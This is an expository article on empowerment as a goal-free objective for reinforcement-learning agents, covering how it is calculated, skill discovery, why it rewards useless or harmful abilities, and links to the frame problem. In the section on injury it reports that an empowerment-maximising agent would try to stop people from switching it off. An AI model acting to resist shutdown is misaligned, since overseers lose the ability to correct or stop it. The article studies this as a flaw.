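# The empowerment frame problem: how to direct an agent's search for control towards skills that serve its goals

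## What is empowerment, and how is it calculated?

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its future. The agent can be an animal, a robot or a program in a simulated world. Its empowerment in a given situation is the largest amount of information, in bits, that its actions can send to later states or sensor readings. If the agent's actions make no difference it can detect, its empowerment is zero. If it can reliably bring about either of two distinguishable outcomes, it has one bit of empowerment, and each doubling of the number of outcomes adds another bit.

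Empowerment is defined without reference to a goal, and researchers in artificial life and reinforcement learning (the training of agents by trial and error on a numerical reward) use it when a goal is missing. An agent with no instructions can keep its options open by moving towards states where its empowerment is high. But a count of distinguishable outcomes gives pointless outcomes the same weight as useful ones, so something else has to steer the agent's search for control towards skills that serve its goals. This is an example of the "frame problem", a term philosophers use in a broad sense for the question of how a system picks out what is relevant without examining everything.

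### A utility function for agents without a task

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, as a replacement for hand-made utility functions, the rules that score situations so that an adaptive system can prefer some to others. Designers usually write such a function for one system and one task, and have to rewrite it when either changes. They noticed that people and animals often pursue things that give them more options. A chimpanzee with high status has more choice of mates, and a person with money can do more things. Players of the board game Othello try to keep many moves open. Someone who does not yet know what to do can reasonably pursue advantages like these and decide later how to use them.

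From this they hypothesized that there is a local and universal utility function that helps individuals survive. "Local" means that an agent can work it out from its near surroundings, without a long history or a map of the whole world. "Universal" means that the same formula applies to any body with sensors and actuators. They took the formula from information theory because a quantity in bits doesn't depend on the task or on the "meaning" of actions and states.

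In *Empowerment*, the standard introduction to the formalism, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) use the example of a corkscrew to explain its appeal. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and they do not simulate their lives with and without one to decide this. Empowerment is meant as a formal proxy for this kind of preparedness. The definition does not establish that empowerment prepares an agent for later tasks, which is a separate hypothesis.

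### The loop of action and perception

The formalism splits everything into the agent's actuator, its sensor and the rest of the world. At each time step, the agent reads its sensor and picks an action. The action changes the world, and the changed world determines the next sensor reading.

To measure an agent's control, we cut the link from its sensor to its actions and let an independent random source pick the actions. Any correlation between actions and later sensor readings must then come from the actions, not from a common cause. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) compares this to taking out the agent's controller and studying the empty shell of its body. The actuator and the later sensor are then the sender and receiver of a communication channel of the kind Claude Shannon analysed in 1948. The channel is completely described by a table of probabilities p(s′|a),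 the chance of each sensor reading s′ after each action a.

Two standard quantities turn that table into a number. Entropy, written H, is the uncertainty about a variable in bits: zero for a certainty, one for a fair coin. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A)$$

The first term measures the variety of outcomes. The second measures the variety that remains once the action is known, which is noise. So an agent scores well if it can produce many different outcomes and control which one it gets.

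Mutual information still depends on how often the agent uses each action. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the distribution over actions that makes the mutual information as large as possible. Empowerment in a state s is the capacity of the channel from that state:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S' \mid s)$$

The maximum matters because mutual information depends on how often the agent picks each action. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2010) describe an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picks all 100 equally often, the outcome is nearly always the same and the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits. The capacity is 1 bit, because the agent can choose between two states and the best distribution reaches each of them half the time.

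The condition on s also matters because an action's effect can depend on the state. Suppose a light switch works normally in one room and in reverse in another. An agent that knows which room it is in has one bit of control over the light. If we pool the two rooms into a single table, each switch position gives light half the time and the capacity is zero. An agent that uses empowerment to decide where to go therefore needs a value for each state, or at least for each situation it can tell apart.

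### Counting outcomes in a grid

In a deterministic world every action has exactly one outcome, so the noise term vanishes and only the variety of outcomes is left. Variety is greatest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, and its value is then the logarithm of their number. As Salge and his co-authors show, empowerment reduces to

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \log_2 (\text{number of distinguishable states the agent can reach})$$

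For example, an agent on a square grid might be able to move in four directions or stay where it is. From an open cell, it can reach five cells with one action, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent in place, just as staying does. Its five actions then have only three possible outcomes, so its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

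Noise lowers empowerment quickly. Suppose an agent has two actions, left and right, each of which succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise produces the other's result. By symmetry, the best policy is to use both equally, so the variety of outcomes is one bit. The noise term is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits, and the empowerment is 1 − 0.469 = 0.53 bits. A 10% failure rate therefore removes almost half the agent's control. At 50% reliability the empowerment is zero. At 0% it is one full bit again, because each action always produces the opposite of its label, and the formula depends only on how reliably actions determine outcomes, not on their labels.

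So far the agent has looked one step ahead. The horizon, usually written n, is the number of steps it looks ahead, and each "action" is then a sequence of n actions. On an open grid an agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, which gives 13 cells for two steps (3.70 bits) and 61 for five (5.93 bits). In a walled maze of 10 by 10 cells, Klyubin and colleagues found one-step values from 1 bit, in the dead ends, to 2.32 bits. Five-step values ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or from 11 reachable cells to 46. Well-connected cells had higher values, although the program was given no definition of a good position in a maze.

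They also put a box on the open grid. If the agent can push the box and its sensor reports the box's position, five-step empowerment rises from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79 near the box, because two paths to the same cell can leave the box in different places. If the sensor doesn't report the box's position, empowerment is the same everywhere, as it would be without the box, even though pushing the box changes the world just as much. Empowerment counts only control over the variables someone has chosen to measure, so its value depends heavily on that choice.

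The length of the horizon is another choice, and it can be too short or too long. With one step, an agent in the middle of a three-by-three prison cell has the same empowerment as an agent in an open field. With 100 steps in the maze above, the agent can reach every cell from every other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits everywhere and it has no reason to prefer any place. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", where all situations look alike to an agent that can do everything.

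### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

With noise, counting no longer works, and one has to search for the best distribution over actions. The usual method is an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto found independently in 1972. It needs the full table p(s′|a) for the state being evaluated and goes as follows.

1. Give every action the same probability. (Other starting points work too, as long as no action starts at zero, because the algorithm can never revive it.)
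2. Compute the average outcome distribution p(s′), weighting each action by its current probability.
3. For each action, compute how far its own outcomes depart from that average: d(a) = Σ p(s′|a) log₂ [p(s′|a) / p(s′)], summed over outcomes. An action with unusual results gets a high d.
4. Multiply the probability of each action by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale so that the probabilities again add up to one.
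5. Recompute d with the new probabilities. The average of d over the actions is the current estimate of empowerment. Go back to step 4 until the estimate stops changing by more than a small threshold.

Consider three actions, two of which lead to state X and one to state Y. Each action initially has probability 1/3, so X has an average probability of 2/3 and Y of 1/3. The two X actions have d = log₂ 1.5 = 0.585 and the Y action has d = log₂ 3 = 1.585. Averaging d over the three actions gives an estimate of 0.918 bits. Step 4 multiplies the probabilities of the X actions by 1.5 and that of the Y action by 3, which gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 after rescaling. The two states are now equally likely, and the estimate is exactly 1 bit, the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states. One round is always enough in a deterministic world, but noisy worlds take more.

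The 2008 paper applied Blahut's algorithm to a classic control problem, a pole hinged to a cart that can push left or right. Ten pushes make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, and the outcome was the pole's final angle, sorted into 101 bins. Past a critical tilt, empowerment fell to zero because the pole would drop whatever the cart did. Klyubin and colleagues then let a controller choose, at each moment, the push that led to the state with the higher empowerment. It kept the pole upright without being told to. Some states in which the pole leaned but was swinging back towards the vertical scored 0.07 bits higher than upright, but the cart could not reach them.

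This result is attractive, but balancing a pole is a favorable case for empowerment because the fall that an engineer would want to prevent also removes every option.

### Why large worlds need learned estimates

The pole example has two possible pushes and four state variables. The method becomes impractical for much larger problems, mainly because there are too many action sequences. With five actions and a horizon of n steps, there are 5ⁿ sequences, which is 3,125 for five steps, almost ten million for ten, and about 95 trillion for twenty. In the version that Jung and colleagues built for continuous states, which replaces sums over outcomes with random samples, the work per round grows with the square of the number of sequences. This computation gives the empowerment of only one state, but an agent that wants to move towards states with high empowerment needs values for many.

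The algorithm also assumes that p(s′|a) is known. Jung and colleagues had their agent first learn a statistical model of its world, which worked for small physical systems at horizons of three or five steps. Listing every outcome is impractical when the state is a camera image.

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by turning the problem back to front. Mutual information is symmetric, so one can also write it as H(A) − H(A|S′), the amount by which seeing the outcome helps an observer guess the action. Guessing is something a neural network can learn. They trained a decoder, q, which looks at the start and end states and assigns probabilities to the action sequences that might have connected them. Replacing the true probabilities with the decoder's gives

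$$I(A;S' \mid s) \;\geq\; H(A \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(A \mid s, S')\right]$$

The right-hand side never exceeds the true mutual information, and the two are equal when the decoder's probabilities are exactly right. The method doesn't require the transition probabilities, because it averages over experience the agent has collected. Training alternates between improving the decoder and shifting the choice of actions towards those the decoder can identify. Mohamed and Rezende report that this method and the exact calculation produced matching behaviour on problems small enough to use both.

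Errors in the decoder lower the estimate. In the earlier example of two actions that succeed 90% of the time, the true value is 0.53 bits. A decoder that answers with 90% confidence recovers that value. One that makes the same guesses with 99% confidence gives 0.32 bits, and one that has learned nothing gives zero. Low measured empowerment can therefore mean either that the agent has little control or that the decoder has not been trained enough to detect the agent's control.

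### Fixed sequences and reactive skills

So far, the agent commits to all n actions in advance and carries them out without observing the results, which engineers call open-loop control. This keeps the mathematics simple, because each sequence counts as one action, and early work on empowerment almost always used it. Salge and his co-authors guessed in 2013 that letting the agent react along the way would make little difference in most scenarios.

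In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) built a world where an agent needs to observe its surroundings between actions. A narrow corridor opens onto a square room with a floor like a chessboard. On one colour only left and right are safe, on the other only up and down, and a wrong move sends the agent to a trap from which it rarely escapes. Safe moves sometimes leave the agent where it was, so an agent that follows a fixed sequence soon loses track of which colour it is on and ends up in the trap. The exact open-loop empowerment, which considers only fixed sequences, is therefore low inside the room and falls as the sequence gets longer. An agent guided by it stays in the corridor, although an agent that looks at the floor before each step can walk anywhere in the room.

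The remedy is to measure empowerment over skills instead of action sequences. A skill is a policy, a rule for choosing each action based on the current state, and skills differ in the states they lead to. (Gregor et al. call them options.) The same guessing game provides the training signal. The agent runs a randomly chosen skill, a network guesses from the final state which skill it was, and the agent earns a reward if the guess is right. In a noisy grid, an agent trained with 30 skills learned to use each one to reach its own small patch. Recognizing 30 equally likely skills perfectly would amount to log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits. Training an agent this way, with no outside reward, is called skill discovery.

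Most recent work uses reactive skills, often checking the state after a random number of steps rather than exactly n. A discount factor sets the average number of steps, with a factor of 0.99 giving an average of about 100.

### Having options and using them

The literature has often failed to distinguish agents that seek empowerment from those produced by skill discovery, which do many different things. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with the example of two hikers on a mountain. An agent that seeks empowerment is like a hiker who climbs to the peak and stays there, in control because trails lead down from it on every side. Skill discovery produces an agent more like a hiker who starts at the peak and exerts control by walking down one trail after another.

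They call the corresponding quantities potential and effective empowerment, and credit the distinction to earlier work by Philippe Capdepuy. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between the choice of skill, Z, and the future state, S₊, for one particular set of skills π started from s:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s) = I^{\pi}(Z; S_{+} \mid s)$$

There is no maximum in it. Potential empowerment is the value that the best possible set of skills would reach from the same state:

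$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s) = \max_{\pi} \, \mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s)$$

Potential empowerment is thus a property of a state, and effective empowerment is a property of a set of skills at a state. On the grid, an agent in the corner that has mastered all three of its outcomes has 1.58 bits of both, so skill discovery cannot increase its effective empowerment there. An agent that seeks potential empowerment would leave the corner. An untrained agent that always stays put in an open cell has no effective empowerment, although its potential empowerment is 2.32 bits.

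The 2005 definition is of potential empowerment, calculated over fixed sequences of actions. It measures what an agent could do, and an agent that maximises it may never do any of those things. Potential empowerment is harder to compute than the other kind, because it requires finding good skills at every state and then finding the best state. Mohamed and Rezende's method and a few successors attempted this, but they worked mainly in small or simple settings. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds by training two policies side by side. One learns skills, and how well a classifier can tell those skills apart gives a lower bound on the potential empowerment of the state they started from. The other takes that bound as its reward and travels to states where the bound is high.

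Such an agent can only seek out places where it already has skills, or similar places to which its estimates generalise. Gregor and colleagues had identified this problem ten years earlier. They argued that an option is worth nothing to an agent that cannot learn to use it, but that an agent should aim for the states where it will have the most control after learning, which may not be the states where it has the most control today.

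## Why does maximising empowerment reward useless and harmful abilities?

Suppose a robot has two actions, one that leaves it holding a tool and one that breaks its arm. If each action always has the same result, the robot has one bit of empowerment. It would still have one bit if one action broke its left arm and the other its right, because empowerment depends on how reliably the actions lead to different outcomes, not on whether those outcomes are useful or harmful.

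### Swapping outcomes leaves the score the same

The proof is short. Written out in full for a fixed starting state, mutual information is

$$I(A;S') = \sum_{a}\sum_{s'} p(a)\,p(s' \mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid a)}{p(s')}$$

The outcome s′ appears in this sum only as an index that picks out probabilities. No term says what the outcome is like. Let f be a relabelling that gives every outcome a new name and never gives two outcomes the same one. Each new name inherits the probabilities of the old one, so the sum contains exactly the same terms in a different order:

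$$I(A;f(S')) = I(A;S')$$

This holds for every distribution over actions, including the best one, so the empowerment doesn't change. Swapping "arm broken" and "arm holding a tool" therefore leaves it the same.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, give the same identity for skills, with Z in place of A. They point out that distance doesn't affect the score either, because enlarging a map of outcomes is also a one-to-one relabelling. If the sensor is precise enough, a robot whose skills move it a millimetre in 30 directions scores as well as one whose skills take it across the room.

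The relabelling has to be one-to-one. If someone calls both results of the robot's actions "arm changed", the robot can no longer produce two different outcomes, and its empowerment falls from one bit to zero. Merging outcomes can lower the score but never raise it. The formula gives no reason to merge some outcomes and not others, so whoever merges them has to supply one. Without outside information, empowerment can separate states only by their controllability, as Ji and colleagues put it in *The Geometry of Empowerment*.

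### Four useful outcomes and twelve injuries

An agent can go to one of three states, A, B or C. It can then take one more step, and every action has exactly one outcome. It can reach eight useful outcomes from C, including the four it can reach from A and B.

| State | Useful outcomes | Distinguishable injuries | Empowerment | Chance of meeting a later request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2 bits | 50% |
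| B | 4 | 12 | 4 bits | 50% |
| C | 8 | 0 | 3 bits | 100% |

The last column is based on the assumption that someone will ask the agent for one of C's eight useful outcomes, each equally likely. C is clearly the best place to wait and B is no better than A, but an agent that maximises empowerment goes to B.

B would have more empowerment than C even with five injuries instead of twelve, because it would then have nine outcomes and 3.17 bits. B's empowerment also doesn't depend on which four of its sixteen outcomes are useful. There are 1,820 ways to pick them, and B has 4 bits in every case. It would still have 4 bits if all sixteen outcomes were injuries.

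Real actions sometimes fail, which probably makes the problem worse, because damage is often easier to do reliably than useful work. A robot that can put a part into either of two slots, but hits the wrong slot 10% of the time, has 0.53 bits of empowerment, the same as the noisy agent described earlier. A robot that can bend either of two fingers out of shape without fail has 1 bit.

### Irrelevant, harmful and momentous outcomes

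A reward function could score a rearranged sand dune at zero, an injury at minus ten and a city-wide blackout at minus a million. Empowerment gives equal weight to the ability to cause each of them, so it can reward useless, harmful and catastrophic abilities. Fixing one of these problems may not help with the others.

Irrelevant options are the easiest to produce in bulk. *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* (2023), a short paper written for a hackathon, gives the example of someone who offers you astronomically many ways to rearrange the sand in a desert. Even ten grains that can each lie in either of two places have 1,024 arrangements. Choosing among them would give an agent 10 bits of empowerment, slightly more than choosing among 1,000 useful tools.

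Experiments with skill discovery have repeatedly run into this problem. *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (2020) describes how a robot can make two skills easy for a classifier to tell apart by raising its arm 9 cm for one and 10 cm for the other, a difference a human observer would barely notice. In one case, an agent seemed to turn clockwise whichever skill it ran. The paper's remedy was to add noise to the classifier's input, which hides small differences and pushes the skills towards larger ones. But larger differences are not necessarily more useful. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) reports that two earlier methods taught Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, only to strike different poses. When Park and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm an object to push, the skill-discovery method DIAYN taught it to wave its gripper about and ignore the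 object.

Part of the reason is that the score has a ceiling, because mutual information between skills and states can't exceed the entropy of the skills, which is fixed in advance. Once the classifier can recognise each of 30 skills by its pose, learning to walk doesn't raise the robot's score. Potential empowerment has no such ceiling if the set of skills can grow. An agent that maximises it would gain from pushing the object, as the agent with the box did, but it would also gain from every additional pose.

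Useless options, such as an arrangement of sand that nobody wants, only waste effort, but harmful ones can also happen by accident or because somebody else brings them about. Maximising empowerment still rewards both. The hackathon paper imagines that somebody gives you a million new ways to make yourself suffer. Added to the four useful outcomes of state A, these would raise its empowerment from 2 bits to 19.9. The paper argues that they would not empower you at all, because you don't intend to use them, and proposes weighting options by how likely you are to value them.

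Empowerment also doesn't account for how important an effect is. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem when considering a penalty on empowerment, meant to keep a robot out of positions from which it could easily do damage. For example, a cleaning robot should not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. The paper concludes that the penalty would not quite work, because empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its surroundings more than how much it affects them. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as one bit, since the agent can only press it or not. Two table lamps that the agent can switch separately count as two bits, so an agent that maximises empowerment would prefer the lamps.

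In the opposite case, an observer writes down everything the agent does. On the open grid, these notes would raise the agent's five-step empowerment from 5.93 bits to 11.6 without letting it go anywhere new, because all 3,125 action sequences would then lead to different outcomes. Penalising empowerment doesn't solve the problem either, because it gives a robot a reason to smash a vase now and so lose the option of breaking it later.

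### Does injury cost an agent its later options?

A defender of empowerment can object that the example with A, B and C doesn't look far enough ahead. A broken arm is an outcome that also limits what the agent can do next, and relabelling outcomes doesn't remove that limit. Over a longer horizon, injured states should score lower on empowerment because the agent can reach fewer outcomes from them.

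Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, treat zero empowerment as a mark of death, meaning that the agent can no longer recover by itself. A robot's empowerment drops to zero when someone switches it off, even if its battery is full. An agent that tries to keep its empowerment above zero therefore protects itself without being told to. They acknowledge that it would also try to stop people from switching it off.

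To check how much of the problem this removes, suppose the agent repeats its choice at every step and the final state records everything it did. In n steps it can then reach 4ⁿ different states from A and 8ⁿ from C. The count for B depends on what the injuries do. If any injury permanently disables the agent, there are 4ⁿ healthy final states and 4(4ⁿ − 1) injured ones. If injuries only hurt and leave every action available, there are 16ⁿ final states.

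| Steps | A | C | B, if injuries disable | B, if injuries only hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| 2 | 4 bits | 6 bits | 6.25 bits | 8 bits |
| 3 | 6 bits | 9 bits | 8.30 bits | 12 bits |

The defender is mostly right about disabling injuries. B is still slightly ahead of C after two steps, but C overtakes it at three, because useful outcomes multiply while a disabling injury ends the sequence. The horizon must be long enough to include the loss, however. If a poison disables the agent on the tenth day, a five-day horizon gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

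Even then, B stays about 2.3 bits above A over long horizons, although it adds only ways to become disabled, because each of those counts as a distinguishable final state. Death can be an exception. If the outcomes are the agent's own sensor readings, a dead agent has none, so twelve ways to die count as one outcome and B is almost level with A. If the outcomes are states of the whole simulated world, the twelve deaths count separately because they leave corpses in different places.

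The reply fails completely for pain, because when injuries hurt but remove no options, B's lead over C grows by one bit with every step.

Temporary harm is a less extreme case. Suppose an injury stops the agent on the open grid from moving for one step, then heals. With a five-step horizon, the agent can reach 41 cells instead of 61, which reduces its empowerment by 0.57 bits. With a 100-step horizon, it can reach 19,801 instead of 20,201, a loss of 0.03 bits. A longer horizon makes an agent more careful about lasting damage and almost indifferent to temporary damage. In a closed maze where the agent still has time to reach every cell, the injury doesn't reduce its empowerment at all.

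These figures come from the formula and a few simple assumptions, not from experiments, and they would differ for other bodies and worlds. But the formula accounts for suffering only to the extent that suffering removes options.

### Keeping a harmful option and practising it

An agent drawn to B need not hurt itself there, because it can seek options without using them, as Guckelsberger and Salge also note. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues define the policy that seeks potential empowerment as the one that maximises the discounted sum of empowerment over all future states. Suppose the agent can stay in B or C indefinitely and looks one step ahead when it computes empowerment. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying in B gives a total of 4/(1 − 0.99) = 400 bits, and staying in C gives 300. A disabling injury would reduce every later term to zero. So the agent goes to B and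 stays among the hazards without touching them.

The agent prefers C instead if it knows that each step in B carries a 1% risk of a disabling slip, because staying in B is then worth only about 201 bits. If a slip would hurt the agent without disabling it, B is still worth 400 bits.

Skill discovery trains the agent by running skills drawn at random, so the agent uses its options. In the usual version, which *ELSIM* (2020) describes, every skill is equally likely. An agent in B that has learned sixteen skills, one for each outcome, injures itself in twelve runs out of sixteen on average. If it learned only four skills, any four of the sixteen outcomes would earn the same 2 bits. Of the 1,820 possible sets, one consists entirely of useful outcomes and 495 consist entirely of injuries. Training tends to find easy outcomes first, so it doesn't choose among these sets at random, but injuries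 can be easy to reach too. Some methods, such as DIAYN, predict the skill from every state in a run, not just the last. With these methods, an injury that freezes the robot in an unmistakable posture might even increase the reward, because the posture identifies the skill for the rest of the run.

In a simulator, a reset repairs the robot before the next run, whereas a physical robot would need a technician. The reply that damage leaves the robot with fewer options is weak during simulated training, because the damage never lasts.

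The two kinds of agent are also harder to separate in practice than in theory. In each training episode, the agent in *Scaling Empowered Agents* first follows the policy that seeks empowerment, then runs a randomly chosen skill from the state it reaches. An agent that would only keep its options open after training may therefore have practised those options during training. In Crafter, a survival game, Ji and colleagues measured empowerment over the agent's inventory alone, because control over the agent's health could include a skill that lowers its health.

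### The frame problem in logic and philosophy

The original frame problem was a technical difficulty in logic. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that decides what to do by deriving, in a formal language, that a certain strategy will achieve its goal. Such a program needs statements about what each action changes, but these statements are not enough.

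The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* illustrates the problem with an example. Suppose a program has rules that painting an object gives it a colour and moving an object gives it a position. If it paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden, it can derive that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because its rules don't exclude the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. Programmers can add a "frame axiom" for each property that an action leaves unchanged, but they need one for almost every pair of an action and a property, which means nearly 100,000 axioms for 100 actions and 1,000 properties. Logicians have since developed systems that let a program assume by default that things stay as they were, and the technical problem is now more or less solved.

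Philosophers adopted the name for a broader problem. In *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett imagines three robots, each of which has to save its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The first knows that the battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, but it pulls the wagon out without realising that the bomb will come too. The second tries to work out every consequence of pulling the wagon, and the bomb explodes just after the robot has proved that the walls will stay the same colour. The third sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding to its list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

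Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how a system without magical powers can respond to what is relevant in its context. The encyclopedia entry shows how much relevance depends on the task. After taking a cup out of a cupboard, a robot that makes tea should note that it can now fill the cup, while a robot that cleans cupboards should note that it can now reach the surface underneath. An agent that maximises empowerment has neither task, so it has no reason to treat either fact as more relevant.

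But the comparison has limits. Dennett's three robots have a clear goal, to save the battery, and fail because they overlook a consequence or run out of time. An agent that maximises empowerment would choose B even with unlimited time and a complete and correct list of outcomes. The problem is how it values those outcomes, so giving it a goal would fix it. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, criticised the philosophers' versions of the frame problem as only superficially related to the original. By that standard, empowerment's problem is even less closely related.

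One famous puzzle from this literature isn't a problem for empowerment. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge therefore changes a property of every particle in the universe, which makes it hard to say that most actions leave most things as they were. But all fridgeons appear and disappear together, so recording them as well as the fridge's switch adds no new outcomes, and the agent still has one bit of empowerment. Sand can inflate empowerment because its grains can move independently.

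### With and without a goal

A goal-free formulation of empowerment uses only the agent's actions, sensors and dynamics. It can penalise an injury that removes options, and Guckelsberger and Salge hope that an agent's need to stay alive can make parts of the world relevant to it in this way. But if two outcomes are equally controllable and leave the agent with the same options later, the relabelling argument shows that no such formulation can prefer one to the other.

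A goal-aware formulation also uses information about what the agent, its designer or its user wants. If that information is complete, it is not obvious what empowerment adds. Suppose the agent knows that it wants a particular one of the four outcomes that A, B and C share. It should go to the nearest of the three states, as an ordinary reward maximiser would. A reward maximiser also keeps options open when that is worthwhile. If it expects a request for one of the eight useful outcomes and earns one point for fulfilling it, its expected reward is 1 in C and 0.5 in A and B, so it goes to C. Adding empowerment to its reward could only pull it towards B.

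A known goal can still be hard to learn from, for instance when the reward comes only at the end of a long task. An agent that also sought control might explore better before it reached the reward. Empowerment would then help the agent learn, but would not help determine what matters.

An agent may know something about its goals but not everything. Suppose it knows only that it will never want an injury. It can then leave the twelve injuries out of the count, which gives A and B 2 bits each and C 3 bits. The agent therefore goes to C, although it doesn't know which of the eight outcomes there it will need.

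## Does high empowerment help with goals the agent does not yet have?

An agent that knows nothing about its future goals can't exclude any outcomes when it measures its empowerment, but control might still be useful to it. Salge and colleagues proposed the "AI Empowerment Hypothesis", which says that an agent that maximises empowerment without a task will behave in ways that help with a range of tasks. They supported it with examples such as the balanced pole and the maze, but noted that the agent won't go to a state someone wants it to reach if that state isn't highly empowered. They left open when empowerment would help with a task that someone specifies later.

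Several experiments have given encouraging results. Jung and colleagues reported that agents guided by empowerment alone behaved much like agents optimised for an explicit criterion. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, added empowerment to the reward of simulated robots. These robots did better early in training than robots trained with rival methods, and about as well at the end. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, trained agents to maximise empowerment before giving them tasks. With a long horizon, this pre-training let the agents learn the tasks from less data.

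But results like these depend on which tasks the researchers chose. A robot lying on its back has few options and is also bad at most things an engineer would ask of it, so control and success probably go together in many robot benchmarks. Finding out when they go together in general requires an assumption about which tasks the agent might face.

### The set of reachable futures

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues make such an assumption and prove what follows from it. They start by describing a future as a list of probabilities. Suppose an agent follows a policy π from a starting state s₀ and stops after a random number of steps. Its chance of stopping in state s is

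$$p^{\pi}(s \mid s_0) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, which sets the average length of a run. Each policy produces one such list, which adds up to one. In a world with three states, we can draw every list as a point in a triangle, with each corner standing for certainty about one state. The points that the agent can reach from s₀ fill a straight-sided region inside the triangle. If the agent has little control, the region is small, because all its policies lead to nearly the same probabilities.

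A skill is a point in this region, and two skills are easy to tell apart if their points are far from each other. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q), which is also what the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm computes for each action. Ji and colleagues prove that

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0) = \min_{q} \; \max_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{P}(s_0)} D(p \,\|\, q)$$

where P(s₀) is the reachable region. To evaluate the right-hand side, choose a centre q, find the reachable point farthest from it, and then move q until this largest distance is as small as possible. What remains is the radius of the region, and it equals the potential empowerment. The best skills all lie at corners of the region, at exactly this distance from the centre.

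For example, the grid agent in the corner can reach any of three outcomes with certainty. The centre gives each outcome a probability of 1/3, and each skill makes one outcome certain, so every skill is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits from the centre, the same value as before.

Ji and colleagues describe highly empowered states as central for this reason. The centre in the theorem is a distribution over futures, so a central state need not be in the middle of a map. They demonstrate this on a five-by-five grid in which some areas are closed to an agent without a key. The agent started at the bottom of a hallway and the key lay at the top. An agent that maximised potential empowerment walked past the middle of the grid, picked up the key without being rewarded for it, and then returned to the middle.

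Doorways can be central too. On a larger grid, Ji and colleagues put a wall across the room with an opening in one corner. Empowerment was highest in the middle of each half when the horizon was short (γ = 0.5), and at the opening when it was longer (γ = 0.95). They explain this with a second formula, in which empowerment measures how much time an agent saves by committing to the right skill. If there are eight equally likely destinations, an agent that picks skills at random needs eight attempts on average to reach a particular one. An agent that runs the right skill needs only one, which is a saving of a factor of eight, or 3 bits.

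### A guarantee for rewards that favour no state

A central position helps if future tasks are spread evenly around it. Theorem 4.3 of the paper guarantees this benefit for worlds with separate, countable states. The agent first learns its skills without any reward. Each state then gets a random reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and the same variance for every state. This distribution is called isotropic because it favours no direction, so no state or combination of states is more likely to matter than any other. The agent sees the rewards and runs the skill with the highest expected reward.

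Let J be the expected reward of that best skill, averaged over all the draws. An agent with only one skill would average zero, so J measures what the choice between skills is worth. The theorem states that

$$J(s_0) \;\geq\; \frac{I(Z; S_{+} \mid s_0)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c \approx 0.8$$

The theorem measures information in natural units, which converts to a guaranteed reward of about 0.34 per bit. The variance of each reward equals the number of states. For example, an agent that can reach either of two states with certainty has 1 bit of empowerment, so the theorem guarantees it a reward of 0.34, while its actual average is 0.80.

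The proof has two steps. The first compares any skill with the average behaviour of the whole set. The best skill earns at least as much as the better of these two, which for rewards of this kind earns, on average, the standard deviation of the gap between them divided by √(2π). An agent therefore benefits from having skills that differ a lot in where they lead. The second step shows that the mutual information can't exceed c times the typical size of these gaps. So an agent with high mutual information must have skills with large gaps, and must therefore do well on average.

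This supports the hypothesis, and Ji and colleagues present it as a partial answer to Salge's question. But the theorem only sets a minimum, which can be far below the actual value. If an agent can reach any of 100 states with certainty, the guaranteed minimum is about 2.3, while the actual average is about 25. The minimum is most informative when the agent has strong control over a few distinguishable outcomes.

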